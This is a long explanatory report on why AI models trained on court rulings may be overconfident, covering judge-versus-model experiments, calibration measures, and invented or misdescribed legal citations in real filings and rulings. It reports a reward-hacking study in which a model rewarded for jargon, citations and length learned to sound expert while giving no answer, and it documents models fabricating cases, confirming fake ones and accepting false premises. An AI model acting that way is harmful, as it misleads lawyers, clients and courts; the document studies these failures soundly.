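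Deciding a case may also reduce the judge's own sense of doubt. The legal scholar Dan Simon's 1998 psychological model of judging drew on judges' own accounts, including Benjamin Cardozo's remark that judges find it surprisingly hard to describe how they decide (Mind Matters, 2023). In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students to rate a set of arguments, decide an invented libel case that depended on them, and rate them again. The students' second ratings had moved towards the verdict they chose. If judges' views shift in the same way, a judge who writes a confident ruling may be honestly describing how the case looked after the decision, but not how hard it was to decide.

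Judges can reach opposite conclusions with equal firmness. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reprints opinions from an experiment in which 61 US federal judges decided an invented car accident case. In one version, two Nebraska residents crashed in Kansas, and the judges had to choose which state's law governed the damages. One judge concluded that the parties' relationship was centered in Nebraska and applied Nebraska law. Another applied Kansas law and wrote that the argument from their shared home state "seems trivial". In these passages, neither judge concedes that a colleague could reasonably disagree.

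Rulings can also leave out what influenced the judge. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges in the war crimes experiment, but Posner and Saran found that none of their written explanations mentioned it.

The main objection to this first step is that courts record disagreement in dissents and reversals. Verrin's case produced two rulings with different sentences. The war crimes experiment used two real precedents from the same tribunal. The 2004 precedent required proof that a defendant's aid was "specifically directed" at the crimes, and the 2014 one held that no such proof was necessary. But a corpus can contain a great deal of disagreement even though hardly any ruling in it expresses doubt. A dissent is usually worded as confidently as the majority opinion, and French courts publish no dissents at all.

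### What next-word training preserves

Suppose 100 defendants confess on the day of their arrest and withdraw their confessions at trial. Courts shorten the sentence in 60 cases and refuse to do so in the other 40. Each ruling reads as though its result were the only possible one.

During training, the model's error on each word is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. If the model gives probability q to the words that announce a shorter sentence, and the rest to the words that refuse one, its average error over the 100 rulings is

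average error = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The error is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6. If q were 0.95, the error would be 1.23. Training therefore pushes the model towards the real split of 60 to 40, although all 100 rulings sounded certain.

A user doesn't see this probability, however. If the software always picks the most probable words, every answer will give a shorter sentence. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, about 60 answers in 100 will give a shorter sentence and 40 will refuse one, all in the same firm tone. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whose work Posner and Saran review, found similar inconsistency when they asked older models which side should win in invented legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the cases, which a user who asked only once would not have noticed.

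A model's confidence can therefore take three forms, which may not match.

| Form of confidence | Example for a withdrawn confession |
|---|---|
| Wording | "The confession calls for a shorter sentence." |
| Stated percentage | "I am 95% confident." |
| Internal probability | 60% for a shorter sentence, 40% against |

Researchers can read internal probabilities from some models. For a model that reasons before answering, asking the same question many times and counting the answers usually works better, because the model's analysis has normally committed it to one side by the time it writes its conclusion.

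Imitation of judges explains models' confident wording well, but it explains overconfident percentages much less well, because judges almost never state percentages and next-word training works against overconfident internal probabilities.

### Rewards that turn a majority into a certainty

Reinforcement learning can undo this. Suppose a developer trains the model on the same 100 cases with an outcome reward of 1 for matching the court and 0 otherwise, and the facts given to the model don't reveal how each case was decided. A model that announces a shorter sentence 60% of the time and refuses one 40% will match the court in 52% of cases on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always announces a shorter sentence will match it in 60%. The reward therefore pushes the internal probability from 60% towards 100%, even though the law is no more settled.

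An honest answer that courts shorten the sentence in about 60% of such cases would receive no reward unless the grader had instructions to accept it. Worked examples can have a similar effect if the teacher model that generated them had access to the outcome and produced arguments only for that side.

Developers usually limit this change by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. A model might also keep some ability to state a sensible percentage even after its verdicts become uniform. But of the three later steps in the argument, the claim about outcome rewards has the clearest mechanism, and it would apply even if judges expressed more doubt.

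### Rewarding the sound of expertise

A reward can also favor the appearance of expertise. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested an extreme version. They trained Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. They used the same kind of policy optimization as the developers of Unilaw-R1, but their reward ignored whether the answer was right:

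reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The formula measured each feature relative to the model's output before training and capped the credit for each one. The model was instructed to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The table shows the results on 320 questions not included in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
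| Responses with a committed yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model committed | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The model's responses became longer and sounded more like a lawyer's, but nearly nine in ten contained no usable answer, which accounts for the whole fall in accuracy. The remaining answers were more accurate, but there were only about 35 of them, so they are weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. In a smaller test, accuracy when the model committed to an answer fell from 54.2% to 20.0% (one correct answer out of five).

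It is unclear whether the model learned to avoid conclusions or was cut off before reaching them. The software limited every response to 256 tokens, and in the second half of training the average response was 250 tokens long. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the limit, and the answer was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that repeating the test with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations.

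They also offer a proof that never committing is the best strategy under a reward like this, but it shows only that a short, correct answer scores worse than a long evasion. A long response that ended in a yes or no would score just as well as the evasion if there were room for it. The reward did not depend on whether a response reached a conclusion, so the token limit may help explain why the responses lacked one.

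The experiment supports the general worry that a model can learn to sound like an expert without becoming more useful. It is poor evidence for the argument about rulings, because the training questions came from a benchmark and the model ended up giving no conclusion instead of a falsely certain one. The experiment was also a single training run on one small model. Developers of legal models normally reward correctness too, as Unilaw-R1's did.

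A milder version could still occur in practice when people choose between pairs of model answers, as lawyers did for Thomson. If they tend to prefer the more assured answer when they can't easily check which is right, training will make the model more assured. Automatic checks can fail similarly. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect responses that merely looked expert, but it depended almost entirely on length. Because the reward was already increasing length, the score rose nearly to its maximum and could no longer separate good answers from bad.

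### How models decide cases that divide judges

If models have absorbed the way judges write, they may decide cases by applying rules, as rulings describe, rather than the way judges actually decide them. Posner and Saran's two experiments are the best evidence on this.

In the war crimes case, a trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. Each participant received one of two conflicting precedents and one of two descriptions of the commander. In the sympathetic description, he had expressed deep regret and later joined a reconciliation commission, while in the unsympathetic one he had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

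The groups differed most when the precedent supported the conviction and the commander was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and law students did so 91% of the time, but only 40% of the judges did. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with different models and settings. The results were closer to the students' than to the judges' in 12 of the 14, and both exceptions came from GPT-4.1.

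Posner and Saran suggest that the models have absorbed an "official story" in which judges apply well-defined rules with little discretion. Training on more rulings would be unlikely to change this, they argue, because the other influences on judges don't appear in the rulings. Prompting did not help much either. When they told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider consequences as well as rules, it still upheld the sympathetic commander's conviction and only added policy reasons for the result that precedent already supported.

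Another of their prompts asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. These forecasts were poor, because they barely changed between versions while the judges' actual rate was 40% in one and 100% in another. But the model upheld the sympathetic commander's conviction in all 25 runs and still predicted that seven of 25 judges would disagree. A model can therefore give the same verdict every time and still give a more doubtful answer to a different question.

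In the car accident case, the injured passenger would receive $750,000 for pain and similar losses under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. Judges told they were sitting in Wyoming had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. Those told they were in South Dakota had to apply a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, treated the law of the parties' shared home state as the correct choice under that standard.

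In all 200 runs, GPT-5 made the choice that the designers considered correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The next table covers the South Dakota versions. The judges' figures are calculated from the published differences between the two groups, and each is based on only a few judges.

| Place of accident | Parties' home state | More sympathetic party | Judges applying home state's law | GPT-5 applying home state's law |
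|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Nebraska | Passenger | 54% | 100% |
| Kansas | Nebraska | Driver | 75% | 100% |
| Nebraska | Kansas | Passenger | 18% | 100% |
| Nebraska | Kansas | Driver | 33% | 100% |

The judges were much less willing to apply the home state's law when it capped damages. They may have thought the cap unjust to a badly injured person and used the loose standard to avoid it. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer, because the legal materials allow exceptions on several grounds. If they are right, GPT-5's identical verdicts make the law look more settled than it is. In the opinion they reprint, GPT-5 dismissed the main opposing precedent as distinguishable and concluded simply that Nebraska law applied.

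This does not prove overconfidence, however, because the prompt asked for a decision, and a judge in the same position would also have to choose. Running one model repeatedly is also more like asking one person 25 times than asking 25 people. A fairer test would be to ask GPT-5 how likely another judge would be to disagree.

The results are also weak evidence on whether rulings are the cause. Law students have read far fewer rulings than a language model is trained on, and they followed precedent too. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 made the designated choice only half the time. All of these models were probably trained on many rulings, so the differences between them may come more from later training, or from how well each model handles long documents, than from the style of the rulings.

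A model that copies a judge's tone also lacks the judge's authority. When the appeal court states that Verrin's sentence is eleven months, that statement sets the sentence, but the same words from a model are only an opinion or a forecast. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) reject proposals to have models settle the meaning of contracts and statutes, and conclude that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Posner takes a similar view of close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" (lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

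### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The usual summary figure, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers commonly group answers by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

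calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group × |confidence − accuracy|)

If the model also gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are right, that group has no gap, and the overall error is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.125.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 60 of 100 defendants who withdrew a confession got a shorter sentence, a model that gave every one of them a 60% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but a lawyer couldn't use it to work out which clients were likely to benefit. Researchers also have to decide what counts as right when judges disagree about what the law requires, because they can't check a claim about the law against what a court did the way they can check a forecast.

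Recent measurements on legal questions are scarce. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three consumer systems on 60 disputes based on Indian contract cases. Each system had to give a verdict and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers counted wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10. Ten of the disputes concerned a 2018 reform that made courts much more likely to order a party to carry out a contract.

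| System | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10, all 60 cases | Accuracy on the ten reform cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 6.7% | 70% |
| Perplexity | 15.0% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 31.7% | 50% |

ChatGPT made no mistakes on the 20 cases about basic rules for forming a contract. John and colleagues suspect that the many rulings from before 2018 outweigh the newer law in the models' training data, much as rulings that apply the overruled Chevron test might in American corpora. This is a guess, because they could not examine the training data.

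It was also unclear whether the reform applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that ruling in late 2024. A good answer would have mentioned this uncertainty. But the prompt told each system to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict, and John and colleagues accept that this may have raised the confidence scores. Their measure also isn't a full test of calibration, since a system that got every case wrong with a confidence of 8 would have a perfect score of 0%.

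*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on questions outside law, found that overconfidence grew as questions became harder, and that models were underconfident on some easier sets, such as questions from the English section of a college entrance exam. If the same pattern holds in law, overconfidence is likely to be worst on contested questions, and models will hedge too much on some routine ones.

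*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they came from the model. A lawyer who asks a model whether it is sure of its analysis may therefore get a less reliable reply than one who pastes the analysis into a new conversation and asks for an assessment.

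General models also struggle with forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several on 300 prediction-market questions. The calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Those models are now about a year old, and the questions were not about law. Training on court outcomes doesn't have to make a system overconfident. The system that Lera and colleagues built for US civil cases also learned from court records, but its task was to produce probabilities instead of legal prose. When it was highly confident of a win or a loss, it was nearly always right.

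The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer, using a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Leading general models differed widely on this measure in the firm's fall 2026 tests, although all of them were probably trained on large numbers of court rulings. This suggests that developers have considerable control over guessing, but a model that rarely guesses on factual questions may still not be cautious about disputed law.

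### Teaching a model to express doubt

The simplest remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. Answering is then worthwhile only if

probability of being right > k ÷ (1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With k = 3, the threshold is 75%, so a model that assigns a 60% probability to a withdrawn confession shortening the sentence should decline to answer. Sahoo and Shenk recorded a score with k = 1 throughout their experiment but did not use it for training.

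One proposed fix is to add a reward for correctness, which would need a weight of more than about 2 for a short, correct answer to compete with a long evasion. Other proposals are to penalize responses without an answer, ask for the answer first and limit the credit for length. But penalizing every missing answer would discourage honest abstention, so the grader would have to distinguish a response that explains why the law is unsettled from one that rambles.

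Abstention is also of limited use on contested questions, because a lawyer whose client withdrew a confession needs to know that the odds are about 60 to 40. A developer could ask the model for a probability and score it with a version of the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the court shortened the sentence and 0 if it did not. Over the 100 cases, a model that always stated 60% would receive an average reward of 0.76, while one that always stated 95% would receive 0.64. Unlike a reward for matching the court, this one encourages the model to report the real split. It does this even when the split reflects a disparity between groups of defendants, so it suits forecasts for lawyers better than recommendations to judges.

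For legal research, the arguments matter more than a numerical forecast. A developer could train a model to set out the best case for each side before it reaches a conclusion. Posner and Saran describe a 2025 method in which GPT-4o received model-written arguments for both the plaintiff and the defendant and predicted outcomes accurately. The model might still have been too sure of its forecasts, since this result covers only their accuracy.

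Dissents are a natural source of such examples. Zheng and colleagues paired the majority opinion with the dissent in 489 US Supreme Court cases, although they built the collection for testing. In each pair, judges reason from the same facts to opposite results. Where courts publish no dissents, developers could use reversed rulings or conflicting rulings from courts of equal rank. Developers would have to label which view prevailed, or the model might cite a dissent as law.

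Models can also express doubt when the task allows it. Zheng and colleagues asked ten frontier models to classify the legal philosophy behind each opinion, and included "hard to say" as an option. Every model chose it more often for questions on which three law-trained annotators disagreed. When most models differed from an annotator, the most common reason was that the model chose "hard to say" and the annotator picked a side. It is easier to be cautious when describing a judge's philosophy than when giving legal advice, but these results suggest that training on rulings does not simply make models certain about everything.

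Developers would need to check that such training doesn't make models express doubt about settled law. In Verrin's jurisdiction, State v. Amsel settles that a same-day confession calls for a shorter sentence, so a model that presented this as an open question would mislead a client as badly as one that claimed certainty about withdrawn confessions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration should be a main criterion for testing models. For legal models, that would mean testing settled and contested questions separately, because excessive doubt about settled questions could hide overconfidence about contested ones.

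## Invented and misdescribed legal authorities

A model can describe the law accurately and still cite a ruling that does not exist or does not support the description. Courts follow the ruling, not the model's summary, so a court will shorten Verrin's sentence on the authority of State v. Amsel only if Amsel exists and held that a same-day confession calls for a shorter sentence.

### Four kinds of false authority

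The table shows four errors a model might make when drafting papers for Verrin's appeal.

| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated citation | "State v. Corlen", a case no court ever decided | Looking up the citation |
| False quotation | A sentence in quotation marks that appears nowhere in Amsel | Searching the text of the ruling |
| Misgrounded citation | Amsel cited for the claim that first-time thieves should not go to prison, which it does not discuss | Reading the ruling |
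| Real ruling that is no longer good law | State v. Brandt, which let judges ignore confessions until Amsel overruled it | A citator, which records how later courts treated each ruling |

A database lookup reliably catches only invented citations. Free Law Project's tool for developers compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it cannot find. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a lookup shows that a case exists and where to read it, but not whether the case supports the argument.

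Some invented citations also pass a careless lookup. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected errors from real US filings. One lawyer cited Tinch v. Video Industrial Services with a Westlaw number that belongs to another case, Dolberry v. Jakob. A program that checks only the number would find a real ruling and accept it. Another lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania ruling, Blackwell v. Eskin, for a rule about defamation that it does not contain, an error that only someone who read the ruling would notice.

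Lookups also raise false alarms when the database lacks a real ruling. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the coverage of the reference database determines the error rate a test reports. This would be a serious problem in Germany, where courts leave most rulings unpublished.

### How a model produces a case that never existed

American citations follow a strict pattern. In "995 F.2d 348", 995 is the volume, F.2d is the second series of the Federal Reporter, and 348 is the page where the ruling begins. This pattern appears in almost every US ruling in a model's training data, so the model learns it very well, but the numbers for a particular ruling may appear only once or twice.

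Suppose a user asks a model for the citation of an obscure appeal. After "995 F.2d", the model gives nearly all its probability to numbers, because a page number almost always comes next. If it has learned nothing about the case, it spreads that probability thinly over hundreds of numbers, and the software still picks one. The result looks like a citation the model has learned well. An example from Liu and colleagues cites 995 F.2d 348 for a case called In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, but the ruling on that page is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

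There is also a theoretical reason to expect such errors. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2023) proved that a well-calibrated model must invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear only once in its training data. Many citations are facts of this kind, since later courts rarely mention most rulings. Developers can still limit these errors by training a model to decline to answer or giving it a database to search.

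### Early tests of general models

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, made the first large measurement of how often language models invent or misdescribe legal authorities. They sampled 5,000 rulings from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked four models, including GPT-4, up to 14 kinds of question about them. Nine kinds, such as who wrote the majority opinion, had recorded answers. For the other five, such as what the central holding was, they asked each question twice and counted contradictions, which gives only a minimum error rate because a model can repeat the same mistake.

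On the questions with recorded answers, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. When asked whether two Supreme Court rulings agreed, the models did little better than guessing. They also contradicted themselves about central holdings in at least 63% of cases.

The models did best on Supreme Court rulings and worst on those of district courts, where most federal cases begin. They were therefore least reliable on the local rulings that ordinary litigants often need. Among Supreme Court rulings, they made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth. Both patterns fit the explanation above, since famous rulings appear in training data much more often than obscure ones.

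Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, such as what year the Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled. The models often supplied a year. Llama 2 rejected most of the false premises, but often by denying that a real case or judge existed.

These models are long out of date. The researchers sampled rulings at random, including many that few lawyers would ever cite, and counted every wrong answer, even a wrong judge's name. So even in 2024, the figures did not estimate how often a legal brief would contain an invented case.

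### Why retrieval does not end the errors

Retrieval should greatly reduce invented citations, because a model can copy a citation from a document instead of reconstructing it. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for a research tool that used retrieval.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; journal version 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims with 202 preregistered questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The three commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

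*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* mistakenly describes the 17% to 33% range as the rate of fabricated citations. An answer could count as hallucinated even if every ruling it cited was real.

The examples show three ways in which retrieval fails:

- **The search finds the wrong document.** The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real ruling by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther.
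- **The model misuses a relevant document.** In a question about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds, a real ruling that no court had overturned. But it relied on that ruling's account of Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Both a lookup and a citator check on Reynolds would have passed this citation.
- **The model accepts a false premise.** A user asked Ask Practical Law AI about Justice Ginsburg's dissent from the ruling that legalized same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but the tool did not correct the user and added further false details.

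Retrieval is hard in law because similar wording does not make a ruling relevant. A ruling from the wrong state or decade may match the question closely, and an exception may override a rule that appears in far more documents.

The questions were also harder than those in typical legal research. Over a third concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, and another 11% had false premises. The error rate in ordinary use was therefore probably lower. The companies have since replaced or updated these tools.

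*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) gives a cleaner measure of the effect of source text, because it tested the same models with and without it. A law graduate checked every law and precedent that the models mentioned in their essays. Compared with prompts containing only worked examples, prompts that also included legal provisions reduced the share of false references for every model, but by widely varying amounts: from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, from 30.8% to 22.8% for OpenAI's o3, and from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o.

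### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the test by Magesh and colleagues on the current Westlaw and Lexis tools. The closest substitute is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three smaller legal products and a group of lawyers. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four products scored within four points of one another and outscored the lawyers. But Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Because vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results probably make the industry's products look better than they are.

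Even in Thomson Reuters' own test of its model Thomson, the cited source failed to support about one claim in six.

Two other studies tested the citations that general models write themselves. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its location.

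| Model | Share of citations hallucinated | Chance of at least one in a brief with 15 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the middle one on the assumption that errors are independent. But errors probably cluster in briefs on obscure subjects, so fewer briefs would be affected than the column shows.

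Newer models also wrote more citations per document and drew on a wider range of cases than GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmark rulings. Even so, GPT-3.5 had by far the highest error rate in the table. A brief based on obscure but relevant rulings could be more useful to a client, if someone checks it. The results cover one company's models and stop a year ago, so they do not show how often today's best models invent cases.

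In a harder test, *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) described the issues in 1,000 real US cases and asked 21 models to name, without searching, the authorities that the court had cited. The best score was 6.8 out of 100. A model that named real and relevant rulings the court had not cited would also score zero, so the score does not measure how often models invented authorities. More worryingly, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific authority instead of admitting uncertainty in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers. Telling the models to express uncertainty reduced the number of confident inventions but did not help them find the right citations.

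Training on legal text made little difference. SaulLM-54B, a model built for law, scored 3.77 on this task, and Llama-3.1-70B, a general model, scored 3.82. The comparison is rough because the two have different base models, but it gives little reason to think that more legal training text will stop models from inventing citations. SaulLM did much better than Llama at finding errors in citations written by someone else (75.6 against 41.4), so legal training may be more useful for checking citations than for recalling them. The scores may be unreliable, because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 at naming the case behind an anonymized description, which is hard to believe.

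### What courts have seen

Invented citations became widely known through Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited rulings ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The models that Dahl and colleagues tested also tended to confirm that any case they were asked about existed. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned both lawyers.

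Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such decisions since April 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) found 149 entries in June 2025. Charlotin listed 1,522 by the end of May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, found 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 by late November.

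The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. This evidence is newer than that of Liu and colleagues, who described steady growth in June, but a delay in finding decisions may explain part of the fall. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The figures for recent months will probably rise as well.

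Most of the people involved represent themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 cases with licensed lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms make up much of the American legal profession and often lack staff to check a brief, so this figure does not prove that they are more careless. The cases also involved large firms, including two with more than 1,000 lawyers.

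Government lawyers make the same mistakes. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search. By then, Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

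Courts usually do not learn which tool produced an error. The tool was named in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Lexis's in three. ChatGPT may appear most often because more people use it. The Westlaw and Lexis cases show that users still need to check the output of paid legal tools.

Charlotin's entries for 20 to 29 May 2026, an ordinary ten-day period, contain 49 decisions, 20 involving lawyers and 29 involving people without a lawyer. In 35 of them, the court found a false quotation or a misdescribed authority, often alongside an invented case. Checking only whether the cited cases exist would therefore have missed at least part of the problem in most of these decisions.

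Five of the 49 decisions ended in a financial penalty, ranging from 100 Canadian dollars to 22,749 US dollars. Warnings were much more common. Some courts went further. An Alabama federal court disqualified a lawyer from the case and barred the lawyer from practicing before it for six months over four false quotations. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

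### Why the counts are not error rates

Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions. The size of the database therefore depends on three things:

decisions listed = filings written with AI × share containing a false authority × share of those that a court notices and discusses

Suppose people file a million documents written with AI, 1% contain a false authority, and courts discuss a tenth of those 10,000. The database would gain 1,000 decisions. It would also gain 1,000 if people filed 100,000 such documents and 10% contained a false authority. Nobody knows the real values, so neither the total nor its growth shows how often the models are wrong.

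Charlotin concludes that there are not many cases, all things considered. This is reasonable for invented rulings, which an opposing lawyer can expose with a quick search. It is less convincing for misgrounded citations, which misdescribe real rulings, because courts may overlook most of them. If models now invent fewer rulings but misdescribe as many real ones as before, the database could record fewer cases while much of the harm remained.

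False citations existed before language models. Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009, and their checking software found several errors in older briefs to state supreme courts. A fair comparison would measure how often lawyers misdescribe rulings with and without AI, but the database records only cases that involve AI.

### False citations in courts' own rulings

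An error in a ruling carries the court's authority, unlike an error in one side's brief. In July 2025, two US federal judges had to withdraw or replace rulings that contained such errors. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey included invented quotations and misreported case outcomes, and an order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi named people who were not parties and misquoted a state law. The judges later told a US senator that Neals's intern had used ChatGPT and Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, and that the drafts had been issued before the usual checks.

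False authorities can also enter rulings through lawyers, because many American judges ask the winning side to draft the order. In Shahid v. Esaam (2025), a Georgia trial court signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, and an appeals court set it aside. In May 2026, a California appeals court reversed the judgment in H.C. v. Contreras. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge in that case as having used AI.

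Such rulings can then become training data. A model will probably learn little from a bad citation that appears only once, but the more famous invented cases appear repeatedly. Judge Castel's order in Mata names the fake cases, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and many later rulings and articles repeat them. A model could learn that name as thoroughly as the name of a real precedent without retaining the fact that the case is fake. Publishers face a similar problem, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases choose to display invented authorities that appear in genuine documents.

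Retrieval is more vulnerable than training because a single bad document can cause an error. If a database still contains a withdrawn order, the software can find it and the model can cite it, with a working link to a real court's text. A checker that treats every citation in a published ruling as genuine would also accept a fake one.

Misdescribed rulings are probably a greater long-term danger than invented ones. If a court misstates what Amsel held and nobody appeals, its ruling becomes another source for the misstatement. Later judges and models may rely on it in good faith, and looking up the citations will not reveal the error.

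Nobody seems to have measured how many false authorities are already in judgment corpora. In science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that at least 146,932 invented references entered research papers in 2025, and that moderation and journal review caught only a fraction. False citations may be caught more often in court rulings because the losing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, though many losing parties have no lawyer to do so.

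### Rules that require verification

Lawyers already have a duty to check their authorities. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, and Judge Castel applied that rule in Mata. Newer proposals would make the duty more explicit. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a Texas proposal under which signers would declare that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that each authority exists and is accurate.

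These rules remove the excuse that a lawyer did not know models can invent cases. They are less likely to help lawyers who know the risk but are short of time. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with false quotations. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the errors, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the rulings, so the citations were still misgrounded. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

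Heavier penalties might deter lawyers, but they are poorly suited to people who represent themselves. Many of these people do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and do not have a subscription to a commercial legal database. A court form with a plain warning and a link to a free lookup tool would probably help them more than a fine.

### Automatic checkers

Software could take over part of the checking. To test this, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeal briefs written before 2022, and planted errors in half of the excerpts from briefs. They gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and let it investigate each citation over several steps. It found 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 score of 55.0%.

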